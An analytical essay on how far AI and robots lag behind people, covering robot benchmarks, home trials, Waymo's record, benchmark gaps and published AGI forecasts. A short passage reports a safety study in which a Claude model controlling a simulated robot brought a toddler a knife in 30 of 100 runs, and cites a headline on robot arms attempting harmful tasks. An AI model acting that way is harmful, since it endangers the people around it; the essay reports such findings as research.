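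BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) allows one second of computing for each step of the simulation. The demonstrations run at about 30 frames a second, so if a step is one frame, a robot may spend up to 30 seconds computing each second of movement. The longest task would then allow nearly 11 hours of computing for 22 minutes of action. A high score therefore wouldn't show that the same system could work fast enough in a real kitchen.

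People completed every one of these tasks by steering the same simulated robot, with the same basic grippers. So for these chores, at least in simulation, the robot's body is good enough and the problem is how it is controlled. The time limit also compares the robot with a person using remote controls, who would presumably be quicker with their own hands.

### Real robots, and who runs the test

RoboArena tests robot models on physical hardware. Nvidia developed it with universities including Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, according to The Star's *A Chinese robotics start-up beat Nvidia on a global AI ranking* (2026). Volunteers run pairs of models and judge which did better, and the results are used to rank the models. Many laboratories can contribute this way, but a ranking doesn't show how often the winning model completes its task. The system is also open to abuse.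 It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams volunteered as judges and then left many of their assigned comparisons unfinished. RoboArena now flags models with few results.

Other tests use measures closer to what buyers want to know. PhAIL records how many items a robot moves from one bin to another per hour and how long it runs between failures. But Robotics and Automation News reports that a robotics company, Positronic Robotics, created the test.

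In its best-known trial, Physical Intelligence demonstrated its robots on tasks set by an outsider. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of household tasks for robots, with bronze, silver and gold medals in five events. Holson had thought home robots were 15 years away, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. By December, Physical Intelligence had shown its robots completing gold-medal tasks in three events, including washing a greasy pan and opening a lock with a key, and silver-medal tasks in the other two. The company collected under nine hours of data for most of the tasks.

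An outsider chose these tasks, so the company couldn't pick only what its robots were good at. But the company ran the trials and counted the successes itself, and its robots failed almost half the time. Rivière and Denain add that the robot using a key was about five times slower than a person and lined the key up without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had trained on those particular locks and might not be able to open others.

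Figure has since published a larger trial in 30 homes that were new to its robots. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that the robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and completed the whole task in 56% of trials. A model trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour completed 9%. If a robot had an independent 56% chance of completing each chore, it would finish all three about 18% of the time. Figure ran this trial itself too, but it counted whole tasks and used unfamiliar homes, so the result is better evidence than an edited video.

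It is often hard to tell how much human help a robot had. 1X sells its NEO home robot for $20,000 and lets owners schedule an expert to supervise it remotely during unfamiliar or complicated tasks. Loki Robotics runs cleaning robots for eight-hour shifts in offices and on campuses, but says that many unusual situations needed a remote operator. At a household contest in Beijing in August 2026, if a person intervened at any point, the judges treated the whole run as remote control and halved its weighting, according to Tao (2026), in *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium*. The judges also interrupted the chores with a parcel delivery, which the robot had to bring in before resuming them.

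Robots have done best in factories and laundries, because these workplaces can arrange the work to suit them. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, Figure's robots moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours in 2025, roughly one every 50 seconds. BMW added safety barriers and partitions and improved the plant's 5G coverage. DYNA Robotics says its robots folded over 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months and that 99% were good enough. In a separate 24-hour run, one of its robots folded more than 850 napkins without human help, at about 60% of a person's speed.

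Both counts come from the companies themselves. The roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed put reliability above 99% for robots that pick mixed items in warehouses, such as Amazon's Vulcan. Vulcan works at close to human speed and calls a person in the rare cases where it gets stuck.

Robots elsewhere are typically three to ten times slower than people. Rivière and Denain don't consider speed the main obstacle, because few people would mind a robot taking half an hour to do the laundry while they are out. They are more worried about transfer, which is a robot's ability to handle objects and rooms it hasn't trained on. Most demonstrations don't test this.

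### A language model at the controls

General-purpose language models have recently started to control robots without a specialised robot model underneath. On AA-Robotics v0.1, a preview benchmark in which models control a physical robot arm, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 in November 2026. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 78 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75. Artificial Analysis says the preview measures how well language models understand, plan and act in the real world, so a high score can come partly from understanding what the task requires.

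The same distinction appears in RoboDojo, an academic benchmark with 42 simulated tasks. GPT-6 Astra briefly led its ranking, ahead of specialised robot models. But Understanding Robots found that this lead depended on tasks that need some general knowledge and only simple handling, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. The model struggled with tasks that need precision, such as putting tubes into a rack. Anthropic similarly found that the latest Claude models still struggled to move a beach ball precisely with a robot dog.

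*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 25 November 2026) describes a harder test. Nine models each controlled a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice runs and then attempted the task in ten new scenes, carrying over only the notes and code it had written. A separate controller kept the robot balanced (Laurente-Ticong, *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*).

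GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest with 71.0, compared with 57.5 for Fable 5.2. But the nine models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. Whenever a model put a box on a shelf, the robot pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers.

Astra's score of 71 is an average across very different skills. It was perfect at playing a toy piano, moving beads on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart and walking to a goal without moving a package. Those four tasks supply 40 of its 71 points. On the other six, it succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts. Fitting the part is real manual work, so the score partly reflects manual skill, but a robot that played the piano well and couldn't load the washing machine would be little use as a home help.

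AI agents are also slow at physical work. GPT-6 Astra has to pause for seconds at a time to plan its next movement, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. Better software can make it much faster. The testing company Robocurve had Astra stand three bottles upright with physical robot arms, a task that would take a person a few seconds. Astra succeeded in five of ten attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. With controls that let it adjust the speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded every time, in four minutes, and the average cost per attempt fell from $164 to $13.

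Researchers disagree about how far this approach will go. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks one large model could eventually handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton thinks Astra is too slow and reacts too little to sudden changes. It is also far too large to run on board a robot, so a robot that relied on it would be stranded if the internet connection failed.

### Why hands lag behind

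The reason robot developers give most readily is a shortage of data. Language models learned from text that people had already put online, but nobody had uploaded a comparable record of robot movements. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Physical Intelligence explains that it therefore has to create its own data. The company replies to pessimists that each new task needs less data as the underlying model improves, and that robots may increasingly learn from people's movements and from their own practice. Figure's jump from 9% to 56% is some evidence for this. But if nine hours of demonstrations give a robot about an even chance at one chore, teaching it the hundreds of chores in a home remains a large undertaking.

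A lack of touch is harder to make up for with more camera footage. A person screwing on a hose can feel the thread catch with their eyes shut. Holson called turning a key "a crazy hard precision skill especially without any force sensing". Physical Intelligence's robot turned the key anyway, which suggests that a camera can replace touch to some extent. But a keyhole is in plain view and a hose behind a sink usually isn't, so success with keys is weak evidence that robots can manage without touch in general.

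Sometimes the hand itself can't do the job. Physical Intelligence's gripper was too wide to go inside a shirt sleeve, and it couldn't peel an orange without a tool. In IEEE Spectrum, Holson doubts that most robot hands can slide the two sides of a plastic bag apart between their fingertips. The developers mostly redesign the gripper or give the robot a tool. This is reasonable for known jobs, and the BEHAVIOR demonstrations suggest that simple grippers are enough for many. Changing a tap needs a good grip in an awkward space, so better hands would probably help.

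Batteries and motors limit how long a robot can work. Rivière and Denain report that the best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a charge, while wheeled ones last 10 to 20 hours but struggle on rough ground. Motors can also overheat. In one set of Robocurve's trials, using arms that cost only $2,999 each, overheating ended 25 of 300 attempts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*. Companies often avoid the battery problem by using wheels or bolting an arm to the floor. Two hours should be enough to change a tap, so battery life matters more for a full day's work.

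Mistakes are more dangerous when a machine can pick things up. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved safely when they described in text what they would do. When they controlled a simulated robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the results don't measure how often robots would fail in everyday use. Robot makers try to reduce the risk with barriers, areas closed to people and remote supervision. Barriers work well in a factory but are not much use in a family kitchen, and supervision still requires a person.

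Production volume is a less serious obstacle than it used to be. The world installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, so robots can clearly be built in large numbers, but most of these repeat a fixed routine. Humanoids are newer. Figure's production line had reached one robot an hour by May 2026, or fewer than 9,000 a year even if it never stopped. PrismaX's *A year of robotics in 10 minutes* (2026) claims that hardware availability is no longer an issue for the field. That may be true for a laboratory that wants a few arms, but supplying millions of households would be much harder. For now, limited supply probably matters less than the frequent failures of home robots.

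### Which physical tasks robots can do

Most of the entries below come from Rivière and Denain's February 2026 review, and newer robots may merit higher ratings on some tasks. A robot is rated as reliable at a task only under the conditions in the last column.

| Task | Status | Best evidence and conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picking mixed items in a warehouse | Done reliably | Above 99%, by roboticists' estimates, in an area closed to people |
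| Folding towels in a commercial laundry | Done reliably | 99% acceptable by the company's count, with uniform items |
| Inspecting pipes and cables underwater | Done reliably | Several years of commercial use, with about two hours of battery life |
| Folding varied clothes | Done sometimes | 95% for T-shirts and shorts and 75% for harder items such as jeans, by the company's count |
| Tidying, folding towels or making beds in an unfamiliar home | Done sometimes | 56% of trials in 30 homes, by Figure's count |
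| Loading a dishwasher | Done sometimes | A Figure demonstration with larger items only, about 40% slower than a person |
| Watering house plants | Done sometimes | Company demonstrations, with spills and water on the leaves |
| Cleaning a whole kitchen after a meal | Not yet shown | Separate demonstrations of the parts |
| Cooking simple meals and learning new recipes | Not yet shown | Single skills such as grilling meat, often with ingredients that people had prepared |
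| Assembling unfamiliar flat-pack furniture | Not yet shown | A robot positioned planks while a person did the screwing |
| Connecting the cables inside a computer case | Not yet shown | Connectors on ports that are easy to reach |
| Changing a tap in an unfamiliar kitchen | Not yet shown | Nearest evidence is the work with cables and connectors |

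## How long earlier gaps lasted

Not long ago, a table like that one would have had research-level mathematics and city driving in its bottom rows. AI models then took 14 months to go from solving three of 48 research-level problems to solving nearly all of a revised set. Cars drove themselves around a mock town in 2007, but 19 years later driverless taxis still serve only parts of some cities.

How long a gap lasted depends on what counts as closing it. It might close when a machine first completes the task, when it matches the people who do the job, when customers can rely on it without a person ready to step in, or when it does a large share of the work. A bookkeeping agent could produce its first clean set of accounts and still be doing hardly any of the country's bookkeeping ten years later.

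The measured length of a gap depends just as much on the starting date. A program called Logic Theorist proved theorems in 1956, and a van built by the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns steered itself along an empty motorway in the 1980s. If counting starts from those early attempts, the gap in mathematics lasted about 70 years, and the first public driverless taxis arrived after about half that time. The mathematics gap looks short only if counting starts when somebody publishes a hard test that models can already partly solve.

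### FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-2 and SWE-bench

Professional mathematicians wrote the 50 problems in the original FrontierMath Tier 4. The problems can take experts weeks to solve, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, but a program can check the answers. In July 2025, Wolf reported in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* that OpenAI's o4-mini led with 6.3%, or three of the 48 private problems. GPT-5 Pro raised the record to 13% in autumn 2025. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in March 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that had defeated every AI, as QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

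Astra took a corrected version of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven others. If a faulty problem always counted as a failure, no model could have scored much above 60% on the old set, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 correct answers would be about 60% of the 30 or so sound problems. The faults probably made both the gap and the final jump look bigger than they were.

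From November 2025, models also had ten times as many tokens per problem, because they had increasingly been running out, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems, with solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the problems Epoch AI had held back, so there is no sign that OpenAI's access helped. This comparison does not cover Astra, which is a later model.

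Nobody has measured a human score on Tier 4, so it is hard to say when models matched people. The problems come from many branches of mathematics, and probably no single mathematician could solve most of them. A model may therefore have surpassed every individual well before it reached 97.6%.

ARC-AGI-2, the puzzle set before ARC-AGI-3, has a clearer human baseline. Each puzzle shows a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid. When ARC Prize released it in March 2025, at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts, and the average tester got about 60% right. The best AI models scored in the low single digits. Google reported 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026, so AI passed the average tester in under a year.

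The puzzles are private, but their format is well known. In its review of the 2025 competition, ARC Prize noted that Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the puzzles' colours correctly in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned colours. The model had presumably seen many similar puzzles in training, which gave it more practice than most of the people who took the test, though that doesn't mean it had memorised the answers.

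Models took longer to do well on SWE-bench, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues published in October 2023 with 2,294 real programming issues. The best model at the time fixed 1.96% of them. OpenAI later had professional developers screen a sample of the issues. They rejected 68% of it, mostly because the issue was unclear or the tests were unfair, and the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified came from the rest. In June 2026, 32 months after the original test came out, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 95.5% on this cleaner set, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026).

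The screening missed some faulty tests. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 issues that models often failed, and found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. If Fable 5's score covers all 500 issues, it failed only 22 or 23, so it passed around 60 of those with faulty tests. A correct fix can pass a faulty test if it happens to match the original developer's fix, which is more likely if the model has seen that fix. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the issues in training.

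Faulty tests can make a gap look longer than it was, as they probably did on Tier 4, and leaked answers can make it look shorter. The standard for success matters more than either. Fable 5's score closes the gap on SWE-bench if passing the tests is enough, but maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the passing submissions they saw from earlier models, and nobody has repeated that study with Fable 5.

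### Why benchmark gaps look short

Histories of AI benchmarks tend to understate how long gaps last, because they leave out many gaps that haven't closed. The famous examples are mostly tests that models have beaten, and a task that no machine can begin to do rarely gets a benchmark.

Researchers choose benchmark tasks that are easy to grade and just beyond what current models can do. Epoch AI includes "expert human superiority" among the usual ingredients of a reasoning benchmark, so the gap has to exist when the test comes out. But a test on which every model scores zero can't rank them, and building a test that may be useless for years is expensive. Gaps on tasks that models can almost do are likely to close soonest, and easy grading shortens them further because it also makes training easier.

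When models catch up, researchers build a harder test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 of the 652 still-unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3%, with a budget of $300 per problem. No person had solved any of the 68, so the low score does not show that people are still far ahead in mathematics.

Tests of paid work are less prone to this selection effect, but Brand and Burnham point out that the tasks in them are still well defined and fairly self-contained. An unbiased estimate of how long gaps last would also include all the tasks nobody has written a test for. The average would then be longer than 14 months, but nobody knows by how much.

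The quick benchmarks are still useful evidence of how long progress takes once the best score is clearly above zero and a program can check the answers. From that point, the rest of the climb has often taken one to three years. The benchmarks are much weaker evidence of how long a task stays at zero. Nobody knows, for instance, whether robots will first change a tap in an unfamiliar kitchen in two years or in 15.

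### Extrapolating the Remote Labor Index

The best score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5% when it began in October 2025. The index is a better guide to ordinary work than a mathematics test because its projects were real freelance jobs and people grade the results.

Claude Fable 5.2 has since beaten Claude Opus 5.5's record of 21.25%. It scored 41.3% (99 of the 240 projects) in the ranking of 10 November 2026, according to *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026), from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. The Center for AI Safety estimates that the score doubles every three months, but at that pace it would pass 100% by the following spring. Since a percentage of projects can't exceed 100%, the trend needs a measure of growth that slows as the score nears that limit.

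The usual choice is the log-odds. If p is the share of projects that an agent passes, the log-odds are

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds are 0 at 50%, 2.20 at 90% and 4.60 at 99%. When L rises steadily, p follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly near the bottom, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top.

A score of 2.5% gives log-odds of −3.66, and 21.25% gives −1.31. That is a rise of 2.35 in just under 12 months, or 0.20 a month. From there, reaching 50% takes another 1.31, which is about six and a half months at the same pace. Reaching 90% takes 3.51, or about 17 and a half months. Fable 5.2's result brings both dates much closer:

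| Latest score used | Rise in log-odds per month | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21.25%, 22 October 2026 | 0.20 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| 41.3%, 10 November 2026 | 0.27 | December 2026 | August 2027 |

One new model moved the 90% date forward by more than seven months between two rankings only 19 days apart, which is a good reason not to rely on either date.

Each row is a line through two points, and the earlier point is based on only six successful projects. If Manus had happened to pass 12 projects in 2025, the second row's pace would be slower and the date for reaching 90% would move to November 2027. If it had passed three, the date would move to early July. The test conditions also became more generous over the year, and some of the rise may not be repeatable because companies can't keep multiplying the budget for a $200 job.

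The remaining projects may also be harder than the ones agents have already done. Welingelichte Kringen reports that agents still struggle most with jobs in which many files have to be consistent with each other, such as building plans. Extending the straight line assumes that agents will master these jobs as steadily as they mastered logos and sound effects. They might, but we can't tell from two data points whether progress will slow later.

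The same method can be tested on FrontierMath Tier 4, where the result is already known. The record rose from three problems to 18 in the eight months to March 2026. A line through those two scores predicts 90% in about January 2027, but Astra passed 97% in September 2026. If the calculation uses only the 30 or so sound problems, and assumes that all the early correct answers were among them, it predicts 90% around September 2026. That prediction would have been quite good, but nobody knew at the time which problems were faulty.

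That is one success, on the kind of task where AI improves fastest. It also tests only whether the curve reaches the top on time. Running one model repeatedly may not be enough to reach it. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that GPT-5 solved 46% of the easier FrontierMath problems at least once in 32 runs. Together, those runs solved only one problem that no other run, by any model, had solved. Further progress had to come from better models or tools, and extrapolating means assuming that these will keep arriving.

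### Driverless cars

In March 2004 DARPA, the American defence research agency, offered a million dollars for a car that could drive itself across 142 miles of desert. The best entry got less than eight miles. In November 2007 the agency held its Urban Challenge on a disused air base in California, where cars had to cover about 60 miles in under six hours, obey traffic laws and deal with other vehicles. Six of the 11 finalists finished, and a car from Carnegie Mellon University won.

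Self-driving cars took longer to arrive than many people expected. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Waymo opened a taxi service with nobody at the wheel to the general public in October 2020, in some suburbs of Phoenix.

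| End of the gap | What happened | Years after March 2004 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First success | Six cars finish the Urban Challenge, November 2007 | Nearly 4 |
| Reliable service | Anyone in part of Phoenix can order a driverless taxi, October 2020 | 16 and a half |
| Human parity | A peer-reviewed study finds fewer serious crashes than with human drivers, 2025 | 21 |
| Wide use | Not yet | More than 22 |

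In a study published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo researchers examined 56.7 million driverless miles and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than they would expect from human drivers in the same areas. The parity date is when this evidence appeared, and the cars may have been safer than people for some time before that.

Waymo's later figures cover 271.3 million miles in five cities up to June 2026, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Its cars had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. At junctions, they had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers. Waymo produced these numbers itself, but only a very bad comparison could account for such a large difference.

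A company can test a mathematics model on Tier 4 in an afternoon, but collecting evidence on the safety of self-driving cars took years because serious accidents are rare. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. The distance is about 3 divided by the human death rate. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the fleet would need 275 million miles, slightly more than Waymo had driven by June 2026.

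Driverless taxis have grown quickly from a small base. Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 in 2026, and expanded from a few markets to 15, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Its cars now travel about six million miles a week without a driver. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, so that is only about one mile in 10,000. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) uses state data to show that Waymo's cars have no passenger for nearly half the miles they travel in California.

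The service also covers limited areas. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates that it covers more than 860 square kilometres around San Francisco but only 130 in Houston, a city more than ten times that size. Until November, Waymo drove on freeways in five regions. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into an active construction zone, where nobody was hurt, and the next day another tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway rides everywhere (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

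Human drivers can misread a row of cones too, but most who see workers and parked diggers realise that they shouldn't be driving there, even if the layout is new to them. Self-driving cars can be much safer than people on average and still make mistakes that few people would, and a regulator will care about both.

FutureSearch's *Waymo weekly paid rides Q4 2026* (2026) also describes two other setbacks in November, a recall of 4,488 vehicles and a two-day pause for storms around San Francisco. A year earlier, Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) had said the company was on course for a million rides a week by the end of 2026, which FutureSearch now considers very unlikely. Still, companies in this field are missing their promises by less, since half a million rides a week is much closer to Waymo's target than no rides was to Musk's promised fleet.

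### Which tasks are like driving?

Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's work on self-driving software, said in his interview with Patel that he had a perfect ride in an early Waymo car around 2014. He calls the progress since then a "march of nines," in which getting from 90% reliability to 99% takes about as much work as getting from 99% to 99.9%. On the log-odds scale, each of those steps is roughly 2.3. At the Remote Labor Index's recent pace, each extra nine would take about nine months, so an agent that reached 90% in August 2027 would then reach 99.9% in early 2029.

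Some jobs don't need the extra reliability. A shop owner who wants a logo can ask an agent for ten, throw away nine and lose only a few minutes. No program can determine which logo is best, but the owner can spot a bad one at once and discard it without harm, so designing logos is more like mathematics than driving. The same is true of finding a bug, speeding up a program and matching invoices to payments, provided somebody checks the result before acting on it.

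Paying the invoices is more like driving. If the agent pays the wrong supplier, the firm may not get the money back, and the cases that matter are the unusual ones, such as when a real supplier changes banks in the same week that a fraudster posing as a supplier claims to have changed banks. Under the rule from *Driving to Safety*, a firm could show with 95% confidence that an agent gets fewer than one payment in 10,000 wrong only after watching about 30,000 in a row go right, which might take a small firm a decade.

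Many jobs combine work that can be redone with work that can't. An agent can draft a contract, have a second agent check it, and redraft it before anybody signs. After the client signs, a missing clause can cost more than the lawyer's fee. An agent planning a school fair can revise the budget many times, but it can't rerun the fair. Based on the record of mathematics and driving, I expect agents to take over the drafts in such jobs years before anyone lets them send the result without a person reading it first.

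Office work may take less time to automate than driving has. Cars have to be built, and Waymo has needed permits and local testing for each new city, while a company can give a better model to all its customers on the same day. The early driving teams also started before modern machine learning, so they spent some of those 22 years without methods that today's agents already have. These differences help home robots less, because they also have to be built, every kitchen is different, and a robot can't undo a mistake such as dropping a pan of hot oil.

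## Published forecasts of when the gaps close

Published forecasts of when AI will match people range from 2028 to 2098. Forecasters disagree about how fast agents will improve, but much of the range exists because they answered different questions. One question is when an AI company would rather lose its programmers than its AI, and another is when machines could do every job, including surgery and roofing.

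### What each forecast would count as success

Most of the widely quoted dates come from a few groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* has answers from a panel of experts, a sample of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, revises its dates every few months, as in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The website Metaculus combines predictions from anyone who signs up.

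The largest source of forecasts is a series of surveys that the research project AI Impacts began in 2016. The respondents are people who publish at leading AI venues. The latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026. The researchers answered it in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Forecast | What counts as success | Physical work? | Condition | Median | Date given |
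| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight-hour tasks (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI completes 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more | No | None | Experts 2030, superforecasters 2028, public 2037 | April–May 2026 |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI outdoes a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | AGI arrives before 2100 | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047 | April–May 2026 |
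| Automated coder (AI Futures Project) | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software | No | None | Mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo's own) | April 2026 |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | One system passes a typed conversation test, two language and maths tests, and an old video game | No | None | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| First general AI (Metaculus) | One system passes a harder conversation test, exams and programming problems, and assembles a model car | Yes, one task | None | October 2032 | July 2026 |
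| Automated AI researcher (OpenAI) | AI does the work of an AI researcher | No | A company target, not a forecast | March 2028 | September 2026 |
| High-level machine intelligence (AI Impacts) | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Yes | Science continues undisrupted | 2042 | December 2024 |
| Full automation of labour (AI Impacts) | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Yes | Science continues undisrupted | 2098 | December 2024 |

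The Forecasting Research Institute's experts can give 2030 for one milestone and 2050 for the other without contradicting themselves. An agent meets the first by completing four in five self-contained software tasks. The second covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single profession in which agents still fall short can delay it.

The 2050 date is also conditional on AGI arriving this century, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. If half of that 80% falls before 2050, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, and it reaches 50% some years later. News reports that give the date without the condition make the panel sound more confident than it is.

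Kokotajlo's date of mid-2028 for an automated coder is a forecast of how valuable AI will be to a software company. A farmer might rather lose all his labourers than his tractor, even though the tractor can't mend a fence. Similarly, when an automated coder arrives, people could still write some code better than any agent, and engineers could still have plenty to do.

Current models would do very well on the school maths exam in Metaculus's easier question, but the question also requires a single system to pass every part and somebody to run the tests. Some of the remaining wait may be for those requirements to be met. Karpathy, who judges agents as he would judge an employee, said in 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, or around 2035.

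Some forecasts depend on how people will later describe the world. In 2025 the institute reported a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. According to the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, it had asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best described AI progress, and it corrected the wording after criticism. An expert who is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid, gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will call it rapid.

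The institute's AGI date has the same weakness, because AGI counts as having arrived when most of the panel agrees that it has. In October 2026, 22.3% of 103 researchers in a poll by the news site Cybernews said that AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. More than half thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. This was a small online poll, but if researchers disagree about whether current models are AGI, a forecast of when most of a panel will agree is partly a guess about how people will use the term.

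Expert forecasts can also vary widely around the median. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts put the likelihood at 81% and another quarter put it at 30%.

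### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asks about high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour separately. Respondents must consider what machines could do, whether or not employers use them, and ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

Because occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people (high-level machine intelligence) can also do every occupation (full automation). Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but the researchers put it decades later in every recent survey round. Portfolio gives the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the dates forecast in 2022 and 2023 for full automation.

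| Survey round | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation | Years between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

AI Impacts randomly assigns the two questions to different researchers, so few if any respondents contradict themselves, but two large random groups should hold much the same views. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey aren't sure why the dates are so far apart, though the definitions and wording probably contribute.

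The order of the questions may partly explain why respondents give later dates for the full automation of occupations than for machines that can do every task. In the AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire, respondents first estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then name an occupation that they expect to be among the last automated, and estimate a date for it, before they are asked about full automation. Somebody who has just considered when a machine could replace a midwife will probably give a later date than somebody who reads "every task" and thinks of spreadsheets.

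Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asks some people how many years it will take for the chance of a milestone to reach 50%, and others how likely the milestone is within a given number of years. People asked the second question tend to give later dates. For example, someone who would answer "20 years" to the first question might say 30% when asked how likely the milestone is within 20 years.

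Analysts then have to fit a curve to each person's few answers and combine the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines how these choices affect the result. When the task and occupation questions from 2023 were combined with equal weight, the median expert gave a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A quarter of the experts gave 1% or less by 2048, while another quarter gave 60% or more. These figures are a more accurate summary of the survey than either headline date, but they are much harder to plan around.

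Changes in the forecast dates may be more informative than the dates themselves. The date by which forecasters gave AI even odds of being able to do every task came 17 years closer between the 2022 and 2024 rounds. Forecasters who use their evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they would revise now. Three revisions in the same direction since 2016 are a reason to expect the next round to move the date earlier again, though they don't prove a bias.

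The 2024 answers were also old by the time they were published. When the researchers gave them, the best model had a time horizon of about 40 minutes, compared with about a working week in METR's latest update. Only about 10% of those invited responded. Portfolio adds that staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew its names from.

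Those staff are likely to expect faster progress. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that most of Anthropic's staff think that by 2030 AI will be capable of at least 80% of what they do now. Only 5% of US workers think the same about their own jobs. It also found that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by then. Anthropic's staff know the newest models well, but they also do the kind of work that agents do best, and many presumably joined because they expected rapid progress.

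### Dates for single tasks

Questions about single tasks avoid some of these problems because people can picture the task. AI Impacts' 2023 survey asked about 39 tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors* reports at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, download and fine-tune a language model without help, or write a song that listeners couldn't tell from a popular musician's new one.

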